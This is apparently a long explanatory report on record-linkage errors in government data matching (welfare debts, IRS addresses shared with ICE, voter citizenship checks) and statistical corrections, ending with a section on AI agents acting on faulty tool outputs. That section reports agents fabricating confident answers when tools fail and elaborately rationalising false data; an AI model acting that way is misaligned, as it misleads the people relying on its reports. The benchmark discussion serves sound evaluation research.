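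The government argued that it was recovering taxpayers' money, that its staff had used averaging for years, and that people could correct their figures online. It counted debts as savings, so a false debt increased the savings it announced as much as a real one. Complaints, press reports and legal challenges exposed the scheme, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income wasn't enough to establish a debt. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission that reported in 2023 found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would not comply with the law. Recalculating a few hundred debts from payslips would also have shown the arithmetic problem.

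### Tax records and immigration enforcement

In June 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the latest addresses of more than 1.2 million people. The IRS wrote a matching script and returned addresses for 47,289 records, about 4% of the list. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined the script in *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026).

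By law, the IRS can answer such a request only if it includes the taxpayer's name and address, so checking the addresses ICE supplied was a legal safeguard. The script checked only that the field contained a five- or nine-digit number. It accepted the ZIP codes 99999 and 00000, and entries such as "failed to provide" followed by a made-up code. A five-digit house number could also pass as a ZIP code.

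The same script also rejected pairs of records that probably belonged to the same person. When ICE gave no taxpayer number, the name and address had to agree exactly, so "AVE" didn't match "AVE." with a full stop. Even when ICE gave a number, "John Michael Doe" didn't match "JohnMichael Doe". Despite this strictness, the script still accepted records that the IRS should have refused.

After TIGTA raised the matter in late 2025, the IRS reviewed its output by hand and estimated that fewer than 5% of the records had incomplete or insufficient addresses. TIGTA looked for examples of errors and did not count them. The IRS may still have found the right person despite a bad address in ICE's file, particularly where a taxpayer number matched. The IRS's estimate therefore covers requests it should perhaps have refused, and the rate of false matches is unknown.

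Courts have disagreed about the programme. Two refused to block it in early rulings, and the IRS says it shared only addresses. But in February 2026 a federal judge wrote that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, FedScoop reported. ICE has agreed not to use the data while the lawsuits continue. Checking the entries against the list of real ZIP codes would have caught many of the bad ones. Reviewing a random sample of the output would also have helped. If only one record in 50 was bad, a sample of 200 had a 98% chance of including at least one bad record.

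### Citizenship checks on voter rolls

The US immigration service set up the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme (SAVE) in 1987 to let agencies check the immigration status of people applying for benefits (American Immigration Council, 2011). In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expanded it to let states check whole voter rolls. According to the League of Women Voters (2025), which is suing over the data sharing, SAVE sends a voter's details to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether the number, name and date of birth agree, whether the person has died, and what its citizenship entry shows.

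A lookup can find the right person and still return the wrong citizenship status. In 2024 Social Security began to update its files automatically when someone became a citizen, but the Trump administration suspended that arrangement the following March, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. A letter to the agency on the Senate Homeland Security Committee's site cites an official estimate that about a quarter of Social Security's records had no citizenship entry. The immigration service says the most common errors involve people who were born abroad to American parents and never obtained a certificate, and children who became citizens automatically through a parent.

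DHS reported that SAVE found more than 10,000 noncitizens and 360,000 dead people in ten states, according to The Daily Signal's *10 States Checked Their Voter Rolls With a DHS Database*. DHS counted 2,549 noncitizens in Georgia, but most of them had only applied to register and were never on the rolls, according to *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026). Georgia's own staff had already stopped most of them, so DHS was largely counting cases the state had handled correctly. When the Justice Department announced "several thousand noncitizens" on the rolls, neither it nor the immigration service would tell NPR whether it had confirmed them (*Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025).

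In *Preventing Alien Voting*, DHS reports more than 250,000 registered noncitizens in four states that had not used SAVE, based on public voter files. That is ten times what SAVE had flagged among some 60 million names by March 2026. Public voter files normally leave out Social Security numbers, so such a search has to rely on weaker identifiers, and false matches are the obvious suspected reason for the higher count.

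The immigration service also reports that SAVE is 98% accurate, down from 99% in 2024. According to The Washington Times (2026), that figure covers only manual checks and measures how often employees reached the right answer on the cases they reviewed. It doesn't measure the share of all voters the system classifies correctly or the share of its flags that are right. A 2% error rate across 60 million voters would mean 1.2 million mistakes, but by March SAVE had flagged only about 25,000 people as potential noncitizens.

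County officials and reporters found many of the errors by contacting the people on the lists. The Texas Tribune counted at least 87 voters flagged in error in 29 Texas counties, including all three of those flagged in Duval County. These counts are uncertain. Travis County told DHS that the state's driver licence agency had already verified the citizenship of 65 of its 97 flagged voters. But state data in another Texas Tribune report showed that only eight of the 26 who had registered at that agency had given it proof of citizenship.

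Texas could have compared its list with those licence records before sending anything to the counties. DHS could have tested SAVE on a sample of recently naturalised citizens, since it keeps naturalisation records. A lawyer for groups challenging the programme told The Washington Times that there had been no extensive testing.

The immigration service responds that states now have an easy tool for ensuring that only citizens vote, and a supporter of the programme said 98% was good for a government system. Georgia's election chief also defended SAVE as valuable after a federal judge blocked states, at least temporarily, from using it in 2026. The review process protects people more in some states than in others, because some give flagged voters a month to prove their citizenship and others suspend them immediately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

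### The Social Security corrections

On 20 October 2026 the Social Security Administration announced the largest clean-up of its number records in its history. *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (Watson, 2026) includes in its total 8.5 million entries with the wrong citizenship that the agency was still correcting. The agency's release, *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026), lists about 42 million completed corrections, made up of 17 million added dates of death and about 25 million blank citizenship entries filled in.

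States had been checking voters against these files since April 2025, so many of the checks used entries that the agency has since changed. Nobody has published how many of the 8.5 million wrong entries described a citizen as a noncitizen, or how many belonged to voters. A test of SAVE on the corrected files would probably produce fewer false flags than the original checks did.

The agency filled the 25 million blanks with data from SAVE, which itself checks Social Security records. This should help people whose naturalisation DHS has on file. But someone who automatically became a citizen as a child through a parent, and whom DHS still lists as a green card holder, may now have the same wrong entry in both systems. An official could mistake the matching entries for independent confirmation, even though one was copied from the other.

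The Social Security Administration has had problems with outdated matching rules as well as with loose matching. Its inspector general found that the outdated rules had left millions of outside records unverified, which limited the agency's ability to stop improper payments (*Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of its Programs*, 2026).

### Why most flags can be wrong when true cases are rare

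The British pilot flagged 1,938 of the roughly 198,000 claimants who were entitled to their money, a false flag rate of about 1%. Yet 46% of its flags were wrong, because only about 2,200 claimants were ineligible.

If a share *b* of people are true cases, and a check finds a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then

share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

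When the false flag rate *f* exceeds the share of true cases *b*, most flags are wrong, even if the check catches every true case. A 2% false match rate is tolerable in the county's court file because 10% of tenants lose their homes. Registered noncitizens are about 300 times rarer than those tenants by the national estimate below, and far rarer still by Georgia's own count.

SAVE's false flag rate seems to be very low. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) describes an examination that found 22% of the people SAVE flagged were citizens. If the same share held for the 25,000 flags among 60 million names, SAVE wrongly flagged about 5,500 citizens, or one in 11,000 names. These figures come from different dates and perhaps different states, so this is only a rough estimate.

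The results of a check with that error rate depend on how many noncitizens are on the roll. AJC (2026) reports that Georgia's officials found 20 noncitizens among more than 8 million registrations in 2024. The table compares a roll like Georgia's with one of the same size that has 2,600 noncitizens, about as many as the national figures imply. It assumes that the check finds every noncitizen on both rolls.

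| Citizens wrongly flagged | False flags on a roll of 8 million | Share of flags that are right, 20 noncitizens | Share of flags that are right, 2,600 noncitizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 1 in 11,000 | 727 | 3% | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80 | 20% | 97% |

The check could wrongly flag at most one citizen in 400,000 for half of its flags to be right on the roll with 20 noncitizens. There may well be more than 20. A later Georgia review found about 430 potential noncitizens who had voted at some point in three decades. But even with 430 noncitizens on the roll, 63% of the flags would be wrong if the check wrongly flagged one citizen in 11,000.

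Georgia's roll has few noncitizens partly because the state holds back doubtful applicants when they apply. Each good check leaves fewer true cases to find, so a larger share of the next check's flags are false. An agency that measures a tool's precision on an uncleaned roll will overestimate how precise it will be when states rerun it every year.

A low share of correct flags is tolerable if a clerk looks up each person in a second file before writing to anyone. With 727 false flags, that might take a few days. A low share is much less tolerable if a flag automatically suspends a registration or payment, because the agency's errors then harm the people it flagged.

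### Why complaints and appeals undercount errors

HMRC told the auditors that complaints about its child benefit checks hadn't risen and that it had paid little compensation. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or 0.2% of the 23,794 whose benefit it had suspended. But after its enquiries, HMRC cleared 14,156 of the people it had suspended, or 59%. The number of phone calls, more than 22,500 by February, was a better indication of wrongful suspensions than complaints or compensation.

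An error appears in the appeal figures only if the person affected learns of the decision, realizes it is wrong, replies in time and can prove it. Suppose 80% of wrongly flagged people read the letter, 60% of those reply, and 70% of those have the right documents. Even if the agency decides every appeal correctly, it will learn of about a third of its mistakes.

Worse, it may count the rest as successes. HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't reply, and Texas told its counties to remove flagged voters who didn't respond. Someone who moved house and never saw the letter is counted with someone who had no right to the money or the vote. Of the roughly 9,500 people whom HMRC first judged ineligible in the rollout, 507 had a reconsideration open in April 2026. The other 9,000 or so include people who were rightly refused, people who gave up and people who never knew, and the figures don't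 separate them.

Appeals provide almost no information about missed matches, because these errors can leave nobody with a reason to complain, as when Social Security's files lacked 17 million dates of death. Appeals also miss harms that the people affected don't know about. A taxpayer whose address went to ICE, for example, would normally have no way of finding out.

The agency's error rate for deaths also counts only the mistakes that someone found. Its inspector general reports that of 5.6 million deaths posted, Social Security found 12,504 (0.22%) to be wrong. This figure is probably closer to the truth than most counts of this kind, because people wrongly listed as dead can lose bank accounts and credit, so many of them will notice and protest. At the same rate, about 38,000 of the 17 million newly added death dates would belong to living people, though old records may be more or less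 reliable than routine ones.

Appeals can also fail to correct a programme even when people win. Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaged income. Centrelink generally did not appeal these decisions to the level at which the tribunal published its rulings, and it kept using the method against everyone else.

A reversal doesn't always prove that the original decision was wrong. HMRC cleared some people based on a phone call, and a few of them were probably abroad. To measure its error rate, an agency needs a random sample of its decisions, including those about people who never replied, and evidence about each case from outside the records it linked.

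## Can an evaluation be corrected for errors it cannot see?

A random check can be more useful for a linked file than for an agency's decisions, because an office that knows how often its linkage misses true matches and makes false ones can calculate the true figures from the recorded ones. The calculation is simple, but estimating the error rates is much harder, and using the wrong rates can make the result worse than leaving the figures uncorrected.

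### Estimating the error rates

*Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) lists the usual techniques and the access each one requires. The last row of the table is a newer technique.

| Technique | What it shows | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check a subsample by hand or against a reliable identity number | Both error rates, for people like those in the subsample | Names and other identifiers |
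| Try to link people who should not link (*negative controls*) | False matches | Identifiers, and certainty that no true match exists |
| Try to link people who should link (*positive controls*) | Missed matches | Identifiers, and proof from elsewhere that a match exists |
| Compare linked with unlinked records | How many people the linkage misses, and what sort | The unlinked records, in a file where everyone should link |
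| Look for impossible links | A minimum number of false matches | Dates, places or other facts that can contradict each other |
| Add invented records and see which ones link | The share of links that are false | The linking fields, and the ability to rerun the linkage |

A checked subsample has to resemble the rest of the data for its error rates to apply there. In one study of children in intensive care, only 2 of the 22 laboratories could supply complete identity numbers for a check. Laboratories that record numbers carefully probably record names and birthdays carefully too, so the error rates measured at those two may be lower than the rates at the other 20.

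The subsample also has to contain enough evicted tenants. A random 500 of the county's tenants would include about 50 who lost their homes. If the linkage found 40 of those, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. To find 50 evictions among unflagged tenants alone, the office would have to contact about 1,125 of them. The office should then report both error rates, because linkages that make quite different errors can score the same on a single measure, as Christen, Ziyad and Nanayakkara (2025) point out in *Consistently evaluating data linkage classification results*.

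Controls take less work because they use people whose outcome is already known. Harron and colleagues describe a study that linked prisoners to a death register. Anyone still in prison when the register ended had to be alive, but the study linked 23 of 7,558 such people to a death, a specificity of 99.7%. It linked 275 of the 311 people known to have died in prison to a death, a sensitivity of 88.4%. These counts don't give the share of links that are correct, because the mix of living and dead people among the controls differs from the mix in the whole study.

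Controls may also be easier to link than other people. The county could use tenants whom a caseworker met at home in December as negative controls and tenants who came to its shelter after an eviction as positive controls. Both groups are in touch with the office, so it probably has better addresses for them than for tenants who have disappeared.

Comparing linked with unlinked records works when every record should have a link, as when researchers in New South Wales joined mothers' hospital records to their babies'. The number of unlinked records is then an estimate of the missed matches, but it is too low because it leaves out mothers linked to the wrong baby. This comparison doesn't work for the court file, because 90% of tenants should have no link.

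A link that puts a man in hospital for a caesarean section is certainly false. Counting such impossible links gives only a minimum for the number of false links, but the count can help estimate how many others look normal. *A general framework for regression with mismatched data based on mixture modelling* (Slawski, West and colleagues, 2024) does this for links between nurses' temporary permits and their full licences in the US state of Washington. In some pairs the full licence was dated before the temporary permit, which is impossible. Wrong pairings should put the two dates in either order about equally often, so one estimate assumes a hidden mismatch for every impossible pair. A second estimate counts any wait of 18 months or more as a mismatch. The estimated share of mismatches ranges from 3.7% to 8.1% for a loose linkage and from 0.4% to 1.0% for a strict one.

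In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) estimate how many links are false by adding invented people to the real file before running the linkage. The invented people have the same mix of birth years, regions and so on as the real ones, and any link to one of them is false. If the county added 1,000 invented tenants to its 10,000 and 18 of the invented tenants linked to a court order, the office would expect about 180 false links among the real tenants. If the real tenants had 980 links in all, about 18% of those would be false.

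They tested the idea on Italian and American surveys in which identity numbers showed which records truly matched. Its estimates of the share of false links were off by about 15% of the true figure on average, compared with 20% to 200% for estimates that relied on the linkage software's own match probabilities. On the Italian data, one widely used package's probabilities implied that 13% of its links were false, while the invented records gave 64% and the true share was 70%. The technique did worse on another package in northern Italy, where it estimated 17% and the true share was 7%. It can't detect missed matches, and the invented people may not resemble the family members and neighbours who cause many real mix-ups.

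### From the recorded rate to the true rate

An office that knows its linkage's sensitivity and specificity can turn round the formula used for the county's trial and get the true rate from the recorded one:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The numerator subtracts the people who seem to have the outcome only because of a false match, and the denominator adjusts for outcomes the linkage missed. In the county, the file lists 9.8% of tenants as evicted, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 98%, so the true rate is 0.078 / 0.78 = 10%.

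The formula also corrects precision, because precision is the eviction rate among flagged tenants. The recorded 48.8% becomes 0.468 / 0.78 = 60%. For recall, the office applies the formula separately to flagged and unflagged tenants. The 488 recorded evictions among flagged tenants become 600, and the 492 among the rest become 400, so the true recall is 600 / 1,000 = 60%. The correction makes the margin of error about 28% wider, before the office accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

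### When the error rates are wrong

Suppose the county has no estimates of its own and borrows the prisoners' figures, 88.4% for sensitivity and 99.7% for specificity. The corrected eviction rate is 10.8%, which looks fine. The correction raises precision from 48.8% to 55%, but recall only from 49.8% to 51%. The borrowed specificity is less than two points too high, but that is enough to leave most of the 172 false evictions among unflagged tenants in the count.

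Specificity matters even more when the outcome is rare. If 1% of tenants lost their homes, the county's linkage would record 2.8%. With the correct specificity of 98%, the formula returns 1%. With 99%, it returns 2.3%, and with 97% it returns a negative number. The office can tell from a negative rate that its figures are wrong, but 2.3% looks like an ordinary result.

The formula also fails if the linkage works better for some scores than for others. In an earlier example, the linkage missed 30% of evictions among flagged tenants and 5% among the rest, with no false matches. An office that knows only the overall sensitivity of 80% will correct the total to 1,000 evictions, which is right, but its corrected precision and recall will both be 52.5% instead of 60%. If the linkage instead misses 10% among flagged tenants and 35% among the rest, the corrected total is again 1,000, but precision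 and recall both come out at 67.5%. The corrected precision and recall can therefore be wrong even when the corrected total agrees with the court's statistics.

Applying the same correction to both groups in a trial can make a false effect larger. When the visits prevented no evictions but made tenants harder to link, the linked files showed 400 evictions in the comparison group and 340 in the model group. Dividing both by 0.8 gives 500 and 425, so the visits seem to have prevented 75 evictions instead of 60. The prisoner study had this weakness too, because it compared death rates between prisoners who had and hadn't been in a psychiatric hospital but corrected both groups with the same two error rates. Harron and colleagues would have preferred separate rates for each group.

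An office that can measure separate rates by group may not need the formula for everything. It can estimate precision directly, to within about four points, by asking 500 flagged tenants what happened to them. Correcting the linked file is still worthwhile for estimating recall, because finding evictions among unflagged tenants takes many interviews, and for later years when nobody repeats the survey.

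### Imputing outcomes from match probabilities

The formula corrects totals but not individual tenants' records. Other methods work on individual links, and the suitable method for an office depends on how it uses the links. *Imputation*, which fills in an uncertain value with a statistical estimate, suits the court file, where the link itself is the outcome.

*Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* (2014) tests a version that uses the match probabilities. The researchers took 20,924 admissions to the two children's intensive care units and used full identifiers to find that 1,496 involved a bloodstream infection caught there. They then linked the admissions to laboratory records again, using only sex, date of birth and a phonetic code for the surname.

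The usual approach accepts the best-scoring link above a cut-off and treats everyone else as uninfected. In the imputation method, called *prior-informed imputation*, a child with a match probability above 0.9 counts as infected and one below 0.2 as uninfected. For those in between, the method combines two pieces of evidence:

- the match probability of the best candidate record
- how often clearly linked children with similar traits, such as age and reason for admission, had an infection.

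If the combined probability of either answer exceeds a preset threshold, the method takes that answer. Otherwise, it draws one at random, using only the pattern among similar children. It makes five copies of the data this way, and the analyst averages the results. The margin of error includes the variation between copies, so it reflects uncertainty about the links.

| Method | Infections found | Infections per 1,000 bed-days | Difference between the two units |
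|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1,496 | 12.9 | 4.5 |
| Best link, first cut-off | 1,316 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Best link, second cut-off | 1,287 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| Imputation, low bar | 1,481 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Imputation, high bar | 1,457 | 12.6 | 4.2 |

The imputation recovered most of what the cut-offs lost, but it did much worse in simulations where identifier errors followed a pattern. In one, 1,000 children had infections, and errors were five times as common in infected children's records as in other children's. The best-link method found 364 infections, imputation with the low bar found 684, and imputation with the high bar found 217. Imputation also didn't help when the errors were concentrated in one hospital. In that case, every method estimated the difference between the units at about twice its true size.

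The researchers call their comparison a best case because they calculated the match probabilities from the true answers. A real linker would have to estimate those probabilities.

The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, whether a link is doubtful is unrelated to the outcome. In *Analysis of Linked Files*, a review of these methods, Kamat and Gutman (2024) advise including the relationships of interest in the imputation. If the county leaves out its model's score, the imputed evictions will be less closely related to the score than the real ones, and the model will look worse than it is. If the county includes the score, it assumes that the model works equally well for tenants with doubtful links and those with clear ones. The evaluation is supposed to test that assumption, and the model may work worst for tenants with doubtful links.

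### Reweighting a regression

The county's follow-up survey, unlike the court file, should contain a record for every tenant. A false match in the survey gives a tenant another person's answers, which distorts a *regression*, an estimate of how an outcome changes with the inputs. In 2005, Lahiri and Larsen proposed a correction that adjusts the inputs without changing the outcomes.

Suppose a survey record linked to one tenant has an 80% chance of being hers and a 20% chance of being her neighbour's. She has £2,000 of arrears and the neighbour has none. An ordinary regression pairs the survey outcome with £2,000. The corrected regression pairs it with the probability-weighted average, 0.8 × £2,000 + 0.2 × £0 = £1,600. Over many records, false links shrink the slope, but averaging shrinks the spread of the inputs by the same proportion, so the corrected slope is right.

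In matrix form, let **Q** hold the probability that each linked outcome belongs to each person. If the true relationship is **y** = **Xβ** plus noise, the linked outcomes have an average of **QXβ**, so the analyst regresses them on **QX** instead of **X**. Kamat and Gutman set out what this requires:

- Everyone in the smaller file has a true partner in the larger one.
- Once the inputs and the linking fields are taken into account, the chance of a link doesn't depend on the outcome.
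- The analyst knows **Q**.

Kaplan, Betancourt and Steorts (2018) add in *Posterior Prototyping* that the method assumes linkage errors affect only the outcome, so every input has to come from the same file. The court file doesn't meet the first requirement, because most of its 5,000 orders belong to people who aren't the county's tenants. The survey could meet it if every tenant replied. The second requirement isn't met if people who lost their homes are harder to link for reasons the files don't record.

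The third obstacle is practical. The standard method scores each pair separately, so the probabilities for one record may not add up to 100%, and rescaling them can introduce bias. In 2009, Chambers suggested a simpler version that needs only the overall share of correct links. It assumes that every record is equally likely to be wrong and that a wrong link is equally likely to lead to anyone. Analysts can instead assume equal error rates only within blocks, such as postcode areas.

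### Mixture models

A *mixture model* treats the linked file as a blend of two kinds of pair. In a correct pair, the outcome follows the regression. In a mismatched pair, the outcome belongs to someone else, so it resembles a random draw from everyone's outcomes. If *h* is the probability that a pair is correct, the chance of seeing outcome *y* for a person with inputs *x* is

*h* × (chance of *y* given *x*) + (1 − *h*) × (chance of *y* in the whole file).

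The fitting procedure starts with a rough regression and calculates how likely each pair is to be a mismatch. It then refits the regression, giving likely mismatches less weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

Suppose 10% of the county's links are false. For one tenant, the regression predicts arrears of £500, with a standard deviation of £50. Arrears across the county also average £500, but with a standard deviation of £200. If her linked record shows £620, the chance that it belongs to someone else is 29%. If it shows £700, the chance is 98%.

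A yes-or-no outcome gives much less information about mismatches, because an eviction or its absence is seldom surprising enough to reveal one. When Slawski and colleagues applied the model to yes-or-no data, comparing people's own reports of nursing home stays with Medicare claims, they supplied the mismatch rate themselves. A later review had identified 59 probable mismatches among 8,665 people, and the researchers combined these with 300 correct links to make a sample with a mismatch rate of 16.4%. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.657 on the correct links alone, 0.613 with the mismatches mixed in and 0.663 after the correction.

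The basic model makes two strong assumptions: mismatches are unrelated to the inputs and the outcome, and missed matches have not removed an unusual group. The first is doubtful if an analyst uses age both to link records and to predict the outcome. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (Bukke and Slawski, 2025) relaxes it by letting the chance of a mismatch depend on the inputs. The model also needs the analyst to choose the right shape for the regression. In one simulation by Slawski and colleagues, the analyst chose the wrong shape, and the model overestimated the mismatch rate by about 10% because it treated people who didn't fit the regression as bad links.

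This is especially dangerous in an evaluation, because a mixture model that starts from the county's predictions will give low weight to tenants whose outcomes contradict them, and the predictions for some of those tenants really were wrong.

Mismatches in training data also make predictive models less accurate. Ben-David, West and Slawski, in *A Novel Methodology for Improving Applications of Modern Predictive Modeling Techniques*, shuffled some outcomes in simulated training data. With 20% mismatches, the prediction error of a random forest rose from 18.4 to 108, and their best correction reduced it to 35.4. In a second simulation with more inputs and less noise, the error rose only from 0.88 to 1.02. One of their corrections moves each prediction away from the overall average. For example, with 20% mismatches and average arrears of £500, a prediction of £580 becomes (580 − 0.2 × 500) /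 0.8 = £600. The simulations gave every record the same chance of a mismatch and had no missed matches, so they provide little evidence about files in which some groups are harder to link.

Restricting the analysis to links that a reviewer has confirmed can bias the estimate, because it over-represents people who are easy to link, as the strict cut-off did in the county's survey. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (Slawski, 2025) corrects for this by weighting each confirmed link by one over its group's chance of a correct link. If the survey's linkage is right for 95% of the tenants with distinctive details and 60% of the others, confirmed links alone give an effect of 2.2 points instead of the true 2. The weights recover the true effect if the reviewer makes no mistakes and chose the records at random.

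### Varying the error rates until the conclusion changes

An office that doesn't know its exact error rates can still use *quantitative bias analysis* to find out which rates would change its decision. The analyst chooses a plausible range for each error rate, recalculates the result across the ranges and looks for the point where the conclusion changes. In a study of children with Down's syndrome, for example, the researchers varied the numbers of missed and false matches, and the share of false matches that joined similar records. The ranges are narrower than the bounds of Fogliato and colleagues, which make no assumption about whom the hidden outcomes belong to.

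The table does this for the county's recall, which the office measured at 49.8%. The rows vary the share of tenants who kept their homes but have a false eviction on file.

| False evictions | Linkage finds 80% of evictions in both groups | 70% among flagged, 90% among others | 90% among flagged, 70% among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| 2% | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| 3% | 67% | 73% | 61% |

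If the office would replace the model only when recall is below 50%, one of the nine cases would change its decision. In that case, there are few false matches and the linkage works much better for flagged tenants than for others. Precision depends almost entirely on the share of flagged tenants' evictions that the linkage finds. Precision is about 69% if that share is 70%, 60% if it is 80%, and 53% if it is 90%. False matches change these figures by at most one percentage point.

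The same approach shows how fragile the trial's measured fall from 9.8% to 8.24% is. If the visits prevented no evictions, the linkage must have found only 64% of the model group's evictions, compared with 80% in the other group. Visits could have affected only the flagged tenants' records, so in that case it must have found about 54% of their evictions. A visit might do that much damage to a tenant's file if caseworkers overwrite old addresses. The office could probably settle the question by checking a few dozen visited tenants who lost their homes.

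Bias analysis is reliable only if its ranges are realistic, and an analyst who wants a result to hold up can choose narrow ones. It also doesn't give the probability that the conclusion is right. Still, it is often the only technique available when nobody can check the links.

### When the analyst has only the linked file

Analysts who receive a linked file without names can't review pairs by hand, run controls or add invented records. They also can't study the people the linkage missed unless the linkage team sends the unlinked records. Kamat and Gutman note that most methods for this situation can therefore account only for false links, and that the results may not hold for everyone in the original files.

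The more refined methods need information that the file often lacks. Imputation uses the candidate records and their match probabilities, and reweighting uses the probability that each link is correct, or at least the overall share of correct links. Bukke and Slawski say that analysts who receive only linked data often can't get these figures. A mixture model can try to estimate the mismatch rate from the data alone, but this works only if the regression has the right form, and it ignores missed matches.

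Linkers could share much of this information without revealing anyone's identity. Doidge and colleagues ask them for match weights, and Harron and colleagues ask for the other likely candidates for each link and, where the linkers used fixed rules, the rule that produced it. The county's linkage team could also run controls before it deletes the names and report the error rates separately for flagged and unflagged tenants. To report the rates separately, it would need the model's scores, which a team that sees only names and addresses won't have unless somebody plans for it before the linkage starts.

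## How often do AI agents act on wrong data?

The corrections described so far apply to a file that a linkage team has already built, but an office can instead have an AI agent look up each case as it comes. An *agent* is a language model that can call *tools*, such as a database query, a web search or a program that sends letters, and chooses its next step based on what they return. An agent managing the county's visits might query a tenant's rent account, search the court file for her name and then book a caseworker. Every tool it calls is an upstream step. When the agent matches a search result to the tenant, it is also doing record linkage, but without a match weight or cut-off that anyone can inspect.

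### How tools go wrong

Tool errors differ mainly in how easy they are to see.

- **Visible failures.** The tool returns an error message or nothing, for example because the court's server timed out.
- **Incomplete returns.** The tool returns part of the data, such as the first 20 of 60 court orders, sometimes with a note that there are more.
- **Silent errors.** The tool returns a wrong result in normal form with no warning, such as another person's court order or last year's address.

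An incomplete set of results without a warning is like a missed match. If the results stop at 20 orders and the tenant's is the 21st, the agent concludes that she has none. A silent error is often like a false match, because the data look right but belong to someone else.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine kinds of fault. In the six visible ones, which include timeouts, failed logins and garbled replies, the tool doesn't run. In the three silent ones (partial, stale and false data), the tool runs normally and only the reply is wrong. If the tool changes something, an agent that distrusts a false reply and repeats its request may make the change twice, for example by double-booking the caseworker.

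Agents notice visible failures far more often than silent errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% probably reflects a tendency to report problems even without detecting an error. If 2% of an agent's lookups returned a wrong value and these rates held, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, because wrong values would be rare. Most flags on a voter roll can be wrong for the same reason.

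*RITE* (2026) tested ten models, including the best available in mid-2026, on online shopping tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 34% of the silent errors and 58% of the explicit ones, and GPT-5.5 detected 28% and 59%. Silent errors cut the ten models' success rates from 72–83% to 28–40%.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separate noticing an error from recovering from it. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and made one tool fail, either once or for the rest of the task. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded with a standard prompt and with one that warned of faulty tools and explained how to recover.

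| Fault | Standard prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% |
| Visible, once | 49% | 76% |
| Visible, permanent | 27% | 40% |
| Silent, once | 6% | 28% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% | 25% |

When a fault is permanent, the agent has to find another tool or, if none exists, stop, so those rows test planning as well as attention. When a silent fault happens only once, the agent only has to call the tool again, yet it succeeded in just 6% of tasks. This low rate therefore mostly reflects errors the agent didn't notice or didn't act on.

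Recovery from faults improves only slowly with model size. Among six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size added about 5 points to the recovery rate, compared with about 18 points to the success rate on fault-free tasks.

An agent can also make up a result when a tool fails to deliver one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident made-up answer. In these runs, the agent had typically accepted the faulty data before any retry.

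### Scores with and without faulty tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added faults to existing tests and compared how 24 models performed with and without them. They chose the kinds of fault by studying logs of real conversations between users and agents. Five kinds affect tools: failed calls, incomplete replies, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant padding. Others, such as contradictory instructions, affect the user's messages.

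The researchers' main rule is that every task must remain solvable, so that a failure reflects the agent rather than an unanswerable question. A language model writes the faults, and the researchers adjusted its instructions to lower a strong reference model's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. They then used the same instructions for every model they tested. Because the instructions were adjusted to do the most damage, the faults are probably worse than those an agent would usually encounter.

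The table shows the share of customer-service tasks that three of the models completed. All three reasoned step by step before acting.

| Model | No faults | Faulty tools | Faulty user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 57% | 65% |

Qwen3-Max led on the clean tasks but lost its lead to GPT-5.2 when the tools were faulty, so a ranking on clean data may not hold in use. Across all models and tests, scores fell by an average of 20.8%. Models that reasoned step by step usually lost a larger share of their score than those that didn't. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning and often found elaborate explanations of why the false information made sense.

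Failed calls lowered the average score the most, to 0.31, although agents notice them most easily. An agent without data often can't finish its task. The score doesn't distinguish an agent that gives up from one that finishes the job for the wrong tenant, so it is a poor guide to which faults are most dangerous.

### Agents that adopt a tool's wrong answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often a wrong value reaches the answer. They gave 14 models three kinds of tool, let each tool run, and then changed only the part of its output that mattered.

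| Tool | Task | Plausible error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A real but wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor for the current one | The answer to a different question, such as "11", or an invented name |
| Second model that writes summaries | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | A main claim replaced with a false one | A false claim added to the true ones |
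| Program that runs code | 300 arithmetic problems | Numbers multiplied or divided by up to 2, half of them with the sign reversed | The same, with factors from about 2 to about 100 |

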